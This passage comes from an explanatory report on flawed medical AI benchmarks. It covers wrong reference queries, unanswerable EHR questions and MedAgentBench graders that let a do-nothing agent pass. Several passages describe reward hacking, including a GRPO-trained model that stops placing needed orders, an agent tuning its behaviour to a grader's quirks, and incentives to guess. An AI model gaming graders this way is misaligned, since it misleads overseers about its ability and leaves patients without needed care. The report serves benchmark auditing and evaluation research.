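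### Wrong reference queries

For a question about a database, the reference is a query instead of a calculator script, and the person who wrote it may have misunderstood the question or the data. In the SpotIt study described earlier, this caused disagreements more often than errors in the system's query did. Two larger audits give an idea of how often it happens, though both used general SQL benchmarks.

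In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) examined subsets of BIRD and Spider 2.0. An AI agent tested each reference query by running further queries on the database, and experts checked every problem it reported. They then looked for similar errors in other questions. They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 Spider 2.0 questions (62.8%).

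Several of the BIRD errors involve patients' ages. The benchmark's formula subtracts the year of birth from the current year, so someone born in December 1950 counts as 70 from January 2020, eleven months too early. A query that calculates age correctly can therefore be marked wrong.

The most common type of error, present in more than half of the faulty questions, came from misunderstanding the data or the database's structure. The error rates also include ambiguous questions, which made up about 30% of the faulty ones in BIRD. These rates don't mean that half of the stored results are wrong, since a flawed query can still return the right result.

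Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) give a much lower figure in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*. They studied 12,340 queries written by language models for BIRD and the original Spider benchmark, and judged the pass/fail verdict unreliable for 1,905 of them (15.4%). A wrong reference query caused 52.1% of these unreliable verdicts, affecting about 8% of all the queries (about 11% on BIRD and 5% on Spider).

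| Audit | What the researchers counted | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu, BIRD subset | Questions with any annotation error | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu, Spider 2.0 subset | Questions with any annotation error | 62.8% |
| Shen and colleagues, BIRD and Spider | Model-written queries rejected because of a wrong reference query | 8% |

The two audits are compatible because they counted different things. Jin and Zhu counted faulty questions, whether or not the fault changed a score. Shen and colleagues counted individual verdicts, so one faulty question could add several to the total or none. They point out that a query can repeat the reference's mistake and pass, but they looked only at queries that had failed, so their figure leaves out those cases.

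Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. They had to change 48 of the questions, including 41 reference queries. One system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost two of its passes because, like the people who wrote the reference queries, it had counted duplicates it should have removed.

Another system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. For 12 of the questions it gained, only the reference query had changed, and CHESS's original query had been right on nearly all of them. On average, the systems moved five places. Coincidental passes had a much smaller effect on overall rankings in the Spider tests described earlier, so wrong references seem more likely to reorder a ranking, though this sample had only 100 questions.

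### Does MedAgentGym have the same faults?

MedAgentGym almost certainly uses the original version of MedCalc-Bench. Xu and colleagues list 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions, the same numbers as the original release. They published in June 2025, before the first revisions of MedCalc-Bench appeared that November. Unless they corrected the labels themselves, their environment has the faults that Ye and colleagues found.

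Those faults would affect training as well as test scores. If a stored answer was wrong, the filter that selected Med-Copilot's training examples would have removed correct attempts and kept any that reproduced the error.

The scores on these tasks are also suspiciously high. If the original labels are right about 78% of the time, an agent that always calculates correctly should score about 78%, or about 82% at the upper end of the uncertainty in the physicians' results. Yet GPT-4.1 scored 86% on MedAgentGym's version of the tasks, and the 7B Med-Copilot scored 90% after training.

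Med-Copilot could have learned some of the labels' regular errors from its training examples, but GPT-4.1 had no such training. The four leading models that Ye and colleagues tested in 2026 scored no higher than 69.4% against the original labels, even with web search and code. The most likely explanation is that MedAgentGym presents or grades the questions in a way that makes them easier. It's hard to treat a score of 86% or 90% as a measure of accurate calculation without knowing what that difference is.

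The database questions, which make up about three-quarters of MedAgentGym, could have similar problems. The error rates for BIRD and Spider don't necessarily apply to them, because different people wrote the queries for different databases. But many of the questions come from EHRSQL's templates, so a mistake in one template's query would appear in dozens of questions, just as the misspelt field affects every Charlson patient with liver disease. A model could earn credit for the mistake during both training and testing if those questions were split between the two.

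Some researchers have moved to newer versions of MedCalc-Bench. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) cites the audits as a reason for using a corrected release, and stresses that models should be compared on one fixed version. When Ye and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same set-up, it scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on version 1.2. Not all of that gain comes from better labels, since version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the test material.

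The corrected releases also have errors. Krohn-Grimberghe used one, MedCalc-Bench Verified, to test models that had been given the formulas. Krohn-Grimberghe then examined 58 questions that GPT-5.2 still got wrong and attributed 19 of them to faulty reference answers or grading. Ten of the 19 came from the script for APACHE-II, a score for severely ill patients. Two parts of that script used different names for the same field, so patients with serious chronic illness didn't get the points they should have.

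## Does the check notice when the records cannot answer the question?

Some questions can't be answered from the records, so there is no right answer to store. Qiao and colleagues give an example in EHR-RobustGym, where an agent had to find the first dose of insulin that a patient received after their blood potassium first exceeded 6.0 mmol/L. (Insulin moves potassium out of the blood and into cells, so doctors use it to treat high levels.) The agent reported 10 units, given at 09:00. The patient did receive that dose, but the high potassium result came at 10:00, and the records show no insulin after that. The agent should therefore have abstained, which means declining to answer.

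A simple query could produce this mistake. For an invented patient 512, it might be:

```
SELECT dose
FROM insulin
WHERE patient = 512
ORDER BY time
LIMIT 1;
```

The query runs without an error message and returns a plausible dose, but it ignores the potassium result. This version includes the missing condition:

```
SELECT dose
FROM insulin
WHERE patient = 512
  AND time > (SELECT MIN(time) FROM labs
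              WHERE patient = 512
                AND test = 'potassium'
                AND value > 6.0)
ORDER BY time
LIMIT 1;
```

The search returns no rows, which is correct here. But it would also return no rows if the potassium had never exceeded 6.0, or if the laboratory table listed the test under another name. The agent has to rule out a faulty search before it can report that no such dose is on record. Even then, a nurse may have given insulin without recording it, so a missing record doesn't prove that no dose was given.

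### Why guessing pays

MedAgentGym excludes database questions with empty results, so a response of "no answer" never matches the expected answer. If an agent's best guess has a probability $p$ of matching, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better choice even when $p$ is 1%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about language-model tests in general. It compares two similar hypothetical models, one that indicates when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher under pass/fail grading, although people would have more reason to trust the other one.

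The same grading affects training. If a model abstains in three of four attempts at a question and guesses correctly in the other, GRPO makes the guess more likely and abstention less likely. Discouraging abstention is reasonable for that question, because the records contain the answer. But if the records contain the answer to every training question, the training data include no case in which abstaining is right.

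A penalty for wrong answers makes guessing less attractive. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, describe a competition that used these scores:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | −c | −c |
| Abstention | 0 | +1 |

If an agent is sure that a question is answerable, it should answer only when its expected score is above zero:

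$$p - c\,(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

The main ranking used $c = 10$, so an agent needed to be more than 91% sure of its answer. About 20% of the questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would have scored 20%. The winning team scored 81.3%, and the last of the eight teams scored −713%.

The organizers also calculated scores with a penalty equal to the number of test questions, so that one mistake outweighed everything a team got right. All eight teams then scored below the program that always abstained, even the winner, whose scores imply that it made only eight mistakes in 1,167 questions. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which the people who run a test have to decide.

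### Questions that the database has no column for

The unanswerable questions in EHRSQL came from the same staff poll as the answerable ones. Some required information the database doesn't hold, such as the date of a patient's next hospital visit, and others required outside medical knowledge, such as which drug to avoid during a procedure. Lee and colleagues turned these questions into 56 templates. They made a third of the validation and test questions unanswerable but put none in the training set.

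A model therefore had to refuse without having seen examples of what to refuse. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty by how widely it spread its probability across possible next tokens. If the uncertainty passed a threshold at any point in a query, the system refused to answer. On the MIMIC-III test questions, this raised the share of the model's answers that were correct from 64.0% to 88.8%, while the share of answerable questions that it got right fell only from 95.4% to 91.1%. But the researchers had set the threshold to refuse a third of the validation questions because they knew that a third were unanswerable, and a hospital wouldn't know that share in advance.

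The original unanswerable questions were also easy to recognize. Lee and colleagues note in their overview of the competition that simple filters, based partly on short runs of words, could remove most of them. The competition therefore included harder ones, such as requests for columns that don't exist.

*SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tests a separate checker that reviews a query before it runs. The checker gets the question, a description of the database and a query written by another model. It can keep the query, correct it, flag the question as ambiguous or reject it as unanswerable. The test has 4,200 items, divided equally among correct queries, incorrect queries, ambiguous questions and unanswerable questions.

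One unanswerable question was whether a patient had family visitors during their first stay in intensive care. The database doesn't record visits, but the model had written a query for them. One ambiguous question was just "Sodium?", and some checkers approved a query that looked up the word "Sodium" in the list of laboratory tests and returned it.

The researchers built several checkers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results show a trade-off:

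| Checker | Correct queries kept | Unanswerable questions caught | Ambiguous questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies the question first, then checks the query | 80.4% | 93.0% | 36.4% |
| Does both in one step | 97.9% | 70.7% | 31.6% |
| Does both in one step, using the first checker's classification | 95.5% | 86.6% | 39.1% |

The first checker caught the most unanswerable questions, but it also lost about a fifth of the correct queries, mostly by refusing questions it should have allowed. The third was a better compromise. All of them caught fewer than 40% of the ambiguous questions, so a doctor who asked something vague would often get an answer to a question they hadn't meant to ask.

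Neither EHRSQL nor SCARE covers the insulin problem. The database has columns for insulin and potassium, so the question would count as answerable in both. EHRSQL would have excluded it, because Lee and colleagues kept answerable questions only if their queries returned at least one valid answer. SCARE's checkers don't have access to the patient's data, so they can't detect that the insulin came before the high potassium result.

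### Changing one condition

EHR-RobustGym was designed to test whether agents notice when the records cannot answer a question. It has 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question. To make a pair, Qiao and colleagues generated a question whose reference query returned an answer, then changed one condition so that the records no longer supported an answer. They ran both queries to confirm the difference and did not alter the database. The agent gets the two questions in separate sessions and isn't told which kind it has.

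Three kinds of evidence can be missing: a record, a value in a record, or a combination of records that meets the question's conditions. GPT-5.4 failed on an example of each:

| What is missing | Question | What the records show | GPT-5.4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record | When did the patient have a certain heart test for the second time during this stay? | The patient had the test once. It is second in a list of four procedures. | The date of the only test |
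| A value | The second insulin entry was marked as administered. What was the dose? | The second entry is marked "Not Given" and has no dose. | 2 units, from the third entry |
| A combination of records | The patient's first stay included a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. What was the earliest potassium result during that stay? | The diagnosis belongs to the second stay. | 4.3 mEq/L, from the second stay |

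The first insulin example also lacks a combination of records, because the dose and the high potassium result both exist but in the wrong order. In all three cases in the table, GPT-5.4's code ran successfully and retrieved the records needed to reject the question.

The last case is less clear-cut. GPT-5.4 wrote in its explanation that the first stay had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, so a doctor reading it would have learned about the mismatch. GPT-5.4 still failed because the grader requires the answer itself to be NULL, the database term for a missing value.

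An agent that returns NULL passes only if the results it saw during the session also show why the records don't support an answer. An empty result can be enough if the query covered the right patient, period and type of record. A crashed query is not enough, and neither is an empty result from the wrong table. In the earlier ostomy example, an agent searched the procedures for something that the hospital files under observations. An agent that made the same mistake here wouldn't earn credit for returning NULL.

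For questions about groups, the agent's instructions also require it to withhold the result and return NULL if fewer than five patients or other units, such as hospital stays, meet the conditions. Of the 1,008 unanswerable test questions, 260 have one to four matching units and fall under this rule. About a quarter of the unanswerable questions therefore test whether an agent follows a reporting rule, rather than whether it notices missing evidence.

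### How well did models handle the two kinds of question?

Qiao and colleagues tested seven models through external services. The models' average success rate was 62.2% on the answerable questions and 37.9% on the unanswerable ones. Leaving out the 260 small-group questions would raise the 37.9% to about 45%, so the reporting rule explains only part of the gap.

The last two columns below, calculated from their results for each kind of missing evidence, show how often each model returned NULL on unanswerable questions and how often the evidence supported that answer.

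| Model | Success, answerable | Success, unanswerable | Returned NULL | NULL responses with valid evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 64.4% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% | 60.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% | 37.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% | 80.6% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 29.0% | 90.8% |
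| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 12.0% | 46.3% |

GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 failed for opposite reasons. GPT-4.1 returned NULL on 80.6% of the unanswerable questions, but only 35.3% of those responses passed the evidence check, so it often gave the right response without establishing that it was right. Kimi-K2.5 almost always had good evidence when it returned NULL, but it answered most of the questions it should have declined. A grader that accepted every NULL would have ranked GPT-4.1 first on unanswerable questions, even though it was one of the weakest models on answerable ones.

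All seven models did worst when the records existed but no combination of them met the conditions. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43.2% of these questions, compared with 58.3% when a record was missing and 65.8% when a value was missing or contradicted the question. It did better on the answerable versions of these questions (83.0%) than on the answerable versions of the other two kinds, so the queries don't seem to have been harder to write. A more likely reason is that the records contain a plausible wrong answer, such as the 09:00 insulin dose.

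Error messages gave the agents little help. GPT-5.4 failed on 44.2% of the unanswerable questions, and in nearly all of those failures none of its programs had crashed. Adding a one-sentence instruction to check for supporting evidence also helped little, raising the seven models' average on unanswerable questions from 37.9% to about 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 6.1 points, while GPT-5.4 lost half a point.

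Other tests have found the same tendency to answer too readily. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, agents review patients' records and return "yes", "no" or one of two indeterminate verdicts, one for missing data and one for cases that remain medically ambiguous after a full review. All 16 systems tested gave definite verdicts when they should have deferred, and they made this mistake more often than they deferred when a definite verdict was possible.

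Giving a model more of the record can make it less likely to notice that the record cannot answer the question. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about conversations based on patient records, all with the correct answer "insufficient information". Four models abstained on 88% to 99% of the questions when they had only the latest visit, but on 70% to 91% when they had all the visits. A longer record probably contains more details that look like an answer. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on these questions, so judging a model also requires testing it on answerable ones.

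### What happens when a model trains on only one kind?

An experiment by Qiao and colleagues shows what a model learns when every training question has an answer. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B by supervised fine-tuning, each on 1,000 successful examples drawn from the same 1,000 pairs of questions. The copies differed in which question from each pair they trained on.

| Training examples | Success, answerable | Success, unanswerable |
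|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answerable | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 unanswerable | 0.0% | 51.8% |
| 500 of each | 30.1% | 29.4% |

The copy trained only on answerable questions learned to run code but not to abstain. On unanswerable questions, 59.6% of its tool calls succeeded, but it completed only 1.1% of the tasks. The original model had succeeded on only 0.5% of these questions, so the training didn't remove an existing skill. The training data simply had no examples of abstaining. MedAgentGym's database questions also lack such examples, so a model trained on them would probably have the same weakness.

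The copy trained only on unanswerable questions scored highest on them but failed every answerable one. The evidence check alone therefore can't identify an agent that abstains too readily, because such an agent can still collect good evidence when abstaining is correct. The answerable half of the test does detect this kind of agent.

Qiao and colleagues used five models and both answerable and unanswerable questions in their main training experiment. After SFT, they trained separate copies of each model further with DPO, PPO or GRPO. The table gives success on answerable questions first, then on unanswerable ones.

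| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then PPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2 / 0.0% | 30.6 / 19.9% | 34.0 / 8.3% | 39.4 / 34.0% | 47.4 / 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 / 0.5% | 33.8 / 22.8% | 23.5 / 33.9% | 29.9 / 22.8% | 51.8 / 39.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1 / 5.9% | 42.4 / 34.7% | 43.1 / 51.2% | 70.4 / 62.6% | 67.9 / 54.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.0 / 0.6% | 48.8 / 40.3% | 49.5 / 54.8% | 62.8 / 58.5% | 62.8 / 37.7% |
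| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 / 0.3% | 52.5 / 31.8% | 25.3 / 45.2% | 25.1 / 23.1% | 49.1 / 39.7% |

SFT improved both scores for every model. The best result was 62.6% on unanswerable questions, from Qwen3-14B trained with PPO, which beat all seven larger models tested without training. This model did about as well on questions from the six question-generating programs reserved for testing (63.7%) as on the familiar types (61.5%). The GRPO version of Qwen3-14B also improved on five other EHR benchmarks.

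Further training sometimes raised one score but lowered the other. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B gained 13 points on unanswerable questions but lost 27 on answerable ones. Its rate of returning NULL on unanswerable questions rose from 48% to about 70%. For Qwen3-4B, that rate fell from 38% to 10% after DPO. The training seems to have changed how often each model abstains in general, without making either much better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

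By contrast, the 14B model returned NULL only slightly more often after PPO than after SFT (73% of unanswerable questions, up from 67%), but the share of its NULL responses with valid evidence rose from 52% to 86%. Its score on answerable questions also rose by 28 points, so it got better at both finding answers and justifying abstentions.

These results come from single training runs, but the losses on one kind of question are a good reason to report both scores. An average would show only a moderate decline for Llama after DPO and hide that the model had become much more cautious and much less useful.

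### Who checks the evidence?

For answerable questions, EHR-RobustGym compares the agent's answer with the stored one, much as other execution-based graders do. For unanswerable questions, a program first checks that the answer is NULL. GPT-5.2 then reads the agent's code and the results the agent received, and decides whether they justify abstaining.

A fixed rule for deciding whether an abstention is justified would be hard to write, because agents can establish the same fact in many ways. One might run a single query with every condition, while another might list all the insulin doses and potassium results and compare their times. But with GPT-5.2 deciding, the verdict no longer depends only on running code. If GPT-5.2 accepts an empty result from the wrong hospital stay, an unjustified abstention passes even though the database is accurate.

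The same grader supplied the rewards for PPO and GRPO. If training taught a model to produce evidence that GPT-5.2 tends to accept too easily, the model's test score would rise along with its reward. A different judge, or a sample of verdicts reviewed by people, could show whether this had happened.

Qiao and colleagues had two reviewers check the 344 test pairs that included at least one question that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed. The reviewers, who had backgrounds in medical AI and experience with EHR databases, examined both questions in each pair, along with the reference queries, their results and the supporting records. They agreed on 338 pairs before discussing the rest, and judged 317 (92%) valid. The researchers corrected the other 27 and reran the affected tests.

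The human audit makes the questions more trustworthy than if a language model alone had checked them. But it left out 664 test pairs and all 4,478 training pairs, which had only automatic checks. It covered the tasks but not GPT-5.2's verdicts on the agents' evidence.

Auditing pairs that both models had failed is an efficient way to find reference errors that cause correct answers to fail. It is less likely to find reference errors that the models also make. For example, a reference query that overlooked insulin recorded under a brand name could wrongly classify a question as unanswerable. An agent that overlooked the same entries would return NULL and might pass, so the audit could easily miss the question.

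## Can an agent pass without doing the clinical task?

EHR-RobustGym accepts an empty answer only if the agent's searches support it. MedAgentBench, the simulated hospital system mentioned earlier, has no such rule. Many of its patients need no order, so an agent can pass some tasks without opening a record.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 tasks and the records of 100 patients. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, these are de-identified Stanford records covering five years of test results, vital signs, diagnoses and orders. Two physicians wrote the tasks, which come in ten types with 30 versions each. In some, the agent must report a fact, such as a patient's age or average blood glucose. In others, it must add to the record, for example by entering a blood pressure reading or a drug order. The agent has eight rounds to finish each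 task.

An agent reads the record with GET requests and adds to it with POST requests. In one type of task, it checks a patient's latest potassium result and orders replacement potassium if the level is low. The rule is to give 10 mEq (milliequivalents, the usual unit for potassium doses) for every 0.1 that the result falls below 3.5. For an invented patient with a result of 2.8, the dose is

$$\frac{3.5 - 2.8}{0.1} \times 10 = 70 \text{ mEq}$$

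The agent must also order a repeat blood test for 8 o'clock the next morning. If the potassium is normal, it should order neither.

In half of the 300 tasks, the agent only has to provide information, and the grader compares its answer with the reference answer. For the other half, the grader also checks the contents of the agent's POST requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best of the 12 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, passed 69.67% of the tasks.

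*MedAgentBench v2*, by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, later added 300 tasks of ten new types. One type is ordering a flu vaccine for patients who are overdue, and another is prescribing naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, for patients who take opioids but don't have it. OpenAI's o3 drafted the new tasks, and a physician chose the ten most relevant types. An agent built on GPT-4.1, with better tools and a more detailed prompt, passed 91% of the original tasks and 88.67% of the new ones.

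### Orders that never reach the record

MedAgentBench doesn't carry out any of the orders. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) read the source code to trace what happens to a POST request. The software checks that the request is well-formed JSON, the text format that FHIR requests use, and then replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully" without changing the patient's record. At the end of the task, the grader searches the transcript for that message and checks the corresponding request.

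In the 150 tasks that can involve an order, no grader checks whether the order is in the record. Sixty of the graders use only the transcript. The other 90 also look something up in the record, such as the patient's latest potassium, but they still judge the order from the transcript.

Jiang and colleagues disclose the missing write in their paper. They explain that only GET requests reach the simulated system and describe their grading as a check on the content of the POST requests. With this design, every model gets the same records and nobody has to reset them between attempts. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept simplifications like this one if the agent can learn about them from its instructions or tools. They object to the software sending the agent a false message that the grader then uses as evidence. They reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers on September 12, 2026.

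A pass on one of these tasks can still be good evidence that the agent wrote a correct order, which is a useful part of the job. For the patient with a potassium of 2.8, the agent has to find the right result, notice that it is low, calculate 70 mEq, and put the dose, drug code and patient number in the right fields.

But a pass can't show that a hospital's system would accept the order, or that the agent would notice if it didn't. A real system might reject the order because the drug code is out of date. The agent would have to read the error message and correct the order, which MedAgentBench never tests when the JSON is well formed. The false message could even cause problems for a careful agent. If it searched the record to confirm its potassium order, it would find nothing and might send the order again, which could be dangerous in a real hospital.

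The rule in the task is also much simpler than real treatment. *Don't stop the heart*, a study of potassium dosing, tested GPT-5-Chat on 20 cases that a panel of clinicians had written to reflect the difficulties MedAgentBench leaves out. The model had to choose the route, the timing of blood tests and any other treatment as well as the dose. Its average accuracy was 45%, and 65% when it had the panel's dosing guidance. The 54 clinicians who reviewed the panel's answers agreed with only about two-thirds of the recommended treatments.

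*ClinEnv* (2026), another test for hospital agents, wrongly describes MedAgentBench as scored by the state of the database after the agent has acted. The mistake matters when people choose between tests, and *PhysicianBench* (2026) compares medical benchmarks partly by whether they check the record after the agent's actions. The 12 models that Jiang and colleagues tested on MedAgentBench scored between 0% and 71.33% on the tasks that can involve an order. Those scores measure how often a model wrote the expected request (or correctly wrote none), and it is unclear how much they would change if the orders were real.

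Reading the record back would not catch every fault either. Bellibatlu and colleagues also audited tau2-bench, a customer-service test whose grader does check the final state. One of its tools adds data to a customer's phone plan and should refuse if the line is suspended, but that check was switched off. The researchers built 1,120 action sequences in which an agent adds data to a suspended line. The grader gave all of them full marks, then failed them all once the tool was repaired. The sequences were designed to expose the fault, so the number doesn't show how often agents run into it.

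### An agent that does nothing

An agent can also pass some tasks without writing an order. In July 2026, Mantravadi and colleagues published results for an agent that used no tools and immediately ended each task with an empty answer. It passed 41.7% of the 600 original and new tasks.

Many of these passes are correct only in a narrow sense, because the patient needed no action. This was true of 70% to 97% of patients in four of the ten new task types. In one type, the agent must stop drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat, if the interval has become dangerously long. Judging from Mantravadi and colleagues' counts, only 3 of the 30 patients needed a change.

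*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score is evidence of an ability only if an agent needs that ability to succeed. An agent can pass for 27 of the 30 QT patients without knowing what a QT interval is.

Suppose that an agent passes a share $a$ of the tasks in which the patient needs action and a share $b$ of those in which the patient doesn't. When 90% of patients need no action, its score is

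$$0.1a + 0.9b$$

The next table compares three invented agents on such a task:

| Agent | Passes when action is needed | Passes when it isn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Acts with some mistakes | 60% | 90% | 87% |
| Never misses a patient but acts too often | 100% | 85% | 86.5% |

The agent that never acts wins, although it leaves every patient in danger on the drug. To beat it, another agent needs

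$$0.1a + 0.9b > 0.9, \quad \text{or} \quad a > 9\,(1 - b)$$

An agent that acts on more than one in nine of the patients who need no action can't meet this condition, even if it treats every other patient perfectly.

The effect is worse in training, at least with GRPO. An untrained model rarely gets an order completely right, so for a patient who needs one, all four attempts usually fail and the model learns nothing. For a patient who needs no order, the model might do nothing in three attempts and pass, then place an order in the fourth and fail. The three passing attempts each get an advantage of 0.5, and the failing one gets −1.5. Almost every update then makes the model less likely to place orders, so it has fewer and fewer chances to learn that an order can earn a reward.

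When Mantravadi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on the uncorrected tasks, its pass rate on tasks that needed action fell to 0% within 200 training steps. The model earned rewards without doing what the tasks were for, which is called reward hacking. Training reinforced whatever passed most often, so the model didn't have to plan or understand the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues' agent can't have scored 88.67% by doing nothing, because its prompt forbade empty answers and an agent that does nothing scores less than half that. But the overall score doesn't show how the agent did on the few patients who needed help. An agent could miss all three QT patients and still pass 90% of the QT tasks. Chen and colleagues describe one such miss. Their agent cancelled an order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug that can lengthen the QT interval, but overlooked a second order that named the drug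 only in free text.

### Correct decisions that fail

The same graders also fail some agents that make the right decision. One of the new tasks is to order a CT scan for a kidney cancer patient if the last scan is more than three months old. The records end in late 2023, but the grader measured the scan's age from the date on the computer running the test. A scan from October 2023 was recent at the time of the simulated visit but would count as years old in a test run in 2026. Mantravadi and colleagues found that this error wrongly marked 4 of the 30 patients as needing a scan, so an agent that correctly ordered nothing for them would fail.

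For three types of task, the graders enforced rules that weren't in the instructions. Some graders required a drug's route to be a plain word such as "IV". FHIR normally records the route as a structured object, so an agent that followed the standard failed. A real FHIR server might reject an order in the form that passed, but MedAgentBench never sends the order to one, so running the test wouldn't reveal the conflict.

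Another undocumented rule affected a task that asks for a patient's average heart rate over the past 6 hours and the past 12 hours. When there were no readings, Chen and colleagues' agent answered with a single −1, the code for missing data. The grader required −1 twice, once for each period, and marked the answer wrong. Chen and colleagues' software also returned at most 200 records per search to save tokens, while the graders could fetch up to 5,000, so an agent could fail because it never had the data that the grader used.

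The ART tests, also by Mantravadi and colleagues, include a similar case. The agent had to check a man's magnesium and order a replacement if it was low. It found the latest result, 1.8, compared it with the lower limit of 1.7, and correctly said he didn't need magnesium. The grader marked this incorrect, apparently because the stored answer was the number 1.8 and the word "false", while the agent had replied in sentences.

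Agents can learn such conventions from the grader's feedback. Chen and colleagues gave their agent a memory built from up to five failed tasks of each type. After each failure, a model received the instruction, the wrong output and the expected response, and wrote a short rule into the agent's prompt. They also told the model to consider what the grader tests. With these rules, the agent's success rate on the original tasks rose from 91% to 98%.

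Some of the rules probably improved the agent's clinical work. For example, it stopped ordering follow-up potassium tests for patients whose potassium was normal. But another rule is to order a new HbA1c test (a measure of long-term blood glucose) if the patient has never had one. The instruction says to order a test if the last result is more than a year old, but doesn't mention patients with no earlier result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it could reasonably be read as requiring no test for those patients. Learning which reading the grader accepts raises the agent's score without improving its clinical ability.

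### The repaired version

Mantravadi and colleagues corrected the benchmark and called the result MedAgentBench-v3. They added the missing format rules to the instructions and fixed the grader's clock at November 13, 2023. They also identified the tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, and removed enough of them that the rest didn't outnumber the tasks needing action within any task type. An agent that does nothing now passes 45 of the remaining 508 tasks (8.9%). The other 463 need action, but "action" includes answering a question, so many of them don't involve an order.

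The reported counts are not fully consistent. A pass rate of 41.7% on 600 tasks is 250 passes. Removing 92 tasks could have cut that to 158 at the lowest, but the repaired version has only 45. The other 113 tasks must have stopped passing for another reason, and the corrections Mantravadi and colleagues describe don't explain them, since the clock affected only four tasks. If the 463 tasks are all the ones that needed action in the original set, an agent that did nothing should have passed 137 of the 600, or 23%. The original graders may have accepted empty answers on some tasks that did need action. The shortcut clearly existed, but 41.7% may not be an accurate measure of its size.

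Some labels may also still be wrong. The repaired version lists all 30 CT patients as needing action, although fixing the clock should have moved four of them to the other group.

The balancing removes surplus tasks in which the right choice is to do nothing, but it leaves task types in which nearly every patient needs an order. For example, 28 of the 30 flu vaccine patients are overdue, so an agent that orders a vaccine for every patient without checking the dates can pass 93% of those tasks. The repaired version has only 45 tasks that need no action, so it is a weak test of whether an agent orders too much.

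In the repaired version, orders still don't reach the patient record. The agent works on a fixed copy of the patient data, and the grader checks the contents of its requests. Mantravadi and colleagues treat this design as an advantage for training, because the same search always returns the same results and a task takes less than a second.

For training, they replaced the simple pass-or-fail reward with a sum of several parts:

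| What the agent does | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the task | +1.0 |
| Sends an order of the right type or structure | +0.10 or +0.25 |
| Places an order for a patient who needs none | −0.15 |
| Finishes without using any tools | −0.20 |

The model gets partial credit because an order has many fields, and a model rewarded only for getting them all right may never start learning. Partial credit alone would encourage the model to order something for every patient, so the researchers added the penalty for unnecessary orders. The last penalty only mildly discourages the empty answer. An agent that finishes immediately still scores 0.8 for a patient who needs nothing, and it could avoid the penalty by running a single irrelevant search.

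### Scores on the repaired version

Mantravadi and colleagues tested six models, with one attempt per task. The results, published in July 2026, separate the two kinds of task:

| Model | All 508 tasks | 463 that need action | 45 that need none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.2% | 61.3% | 71.1% |
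| Mistral Large | 50.4% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.6% | 23.8% | 66.7% |
| An agent that does nothing | 8.9% | 0% | 100% |

Claude scored low mostly because of formatting problems, which led the test software to reject 443 of its 554 responses. Every model except GPT-4o did better when no action was needed, and Mantravadi and colleagues conclude that most models are better at taking no action when none is needed than at acting correctly.

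That conclusion is plausible, but the two columns cover different types of task. All six models failed all 30 heart-rate tasks, even after the researchers documented the required format. When models this different all score zero, the grader or the instructions are more likely to be the cause than the models' ability. Without those 30 tasks, GPT-5.5 would have passed about 83% of the tasks that need action, and its gap between the two columns would shrink from 16 points to about 11.

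Unclear instructions may have affected other task types too. On the HbA1c tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 3% and the much older GPT-4o passed 47%. GPT-4o is unlikely to be better at comparing dates. Chen and colleagues had found that the instructions were ambiguous about what to do when a patient has no earlier result, and the models may have interpreted them differently.

The scores are also out of date, since the newer GPT-6.1 Terra passed every MedAgentBench task in the small MedUIGym sample. A perfect score on the original tasks is no longer much evidence of a model's ability, particularly if some of the patients needed no action.

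### What did training achieve?

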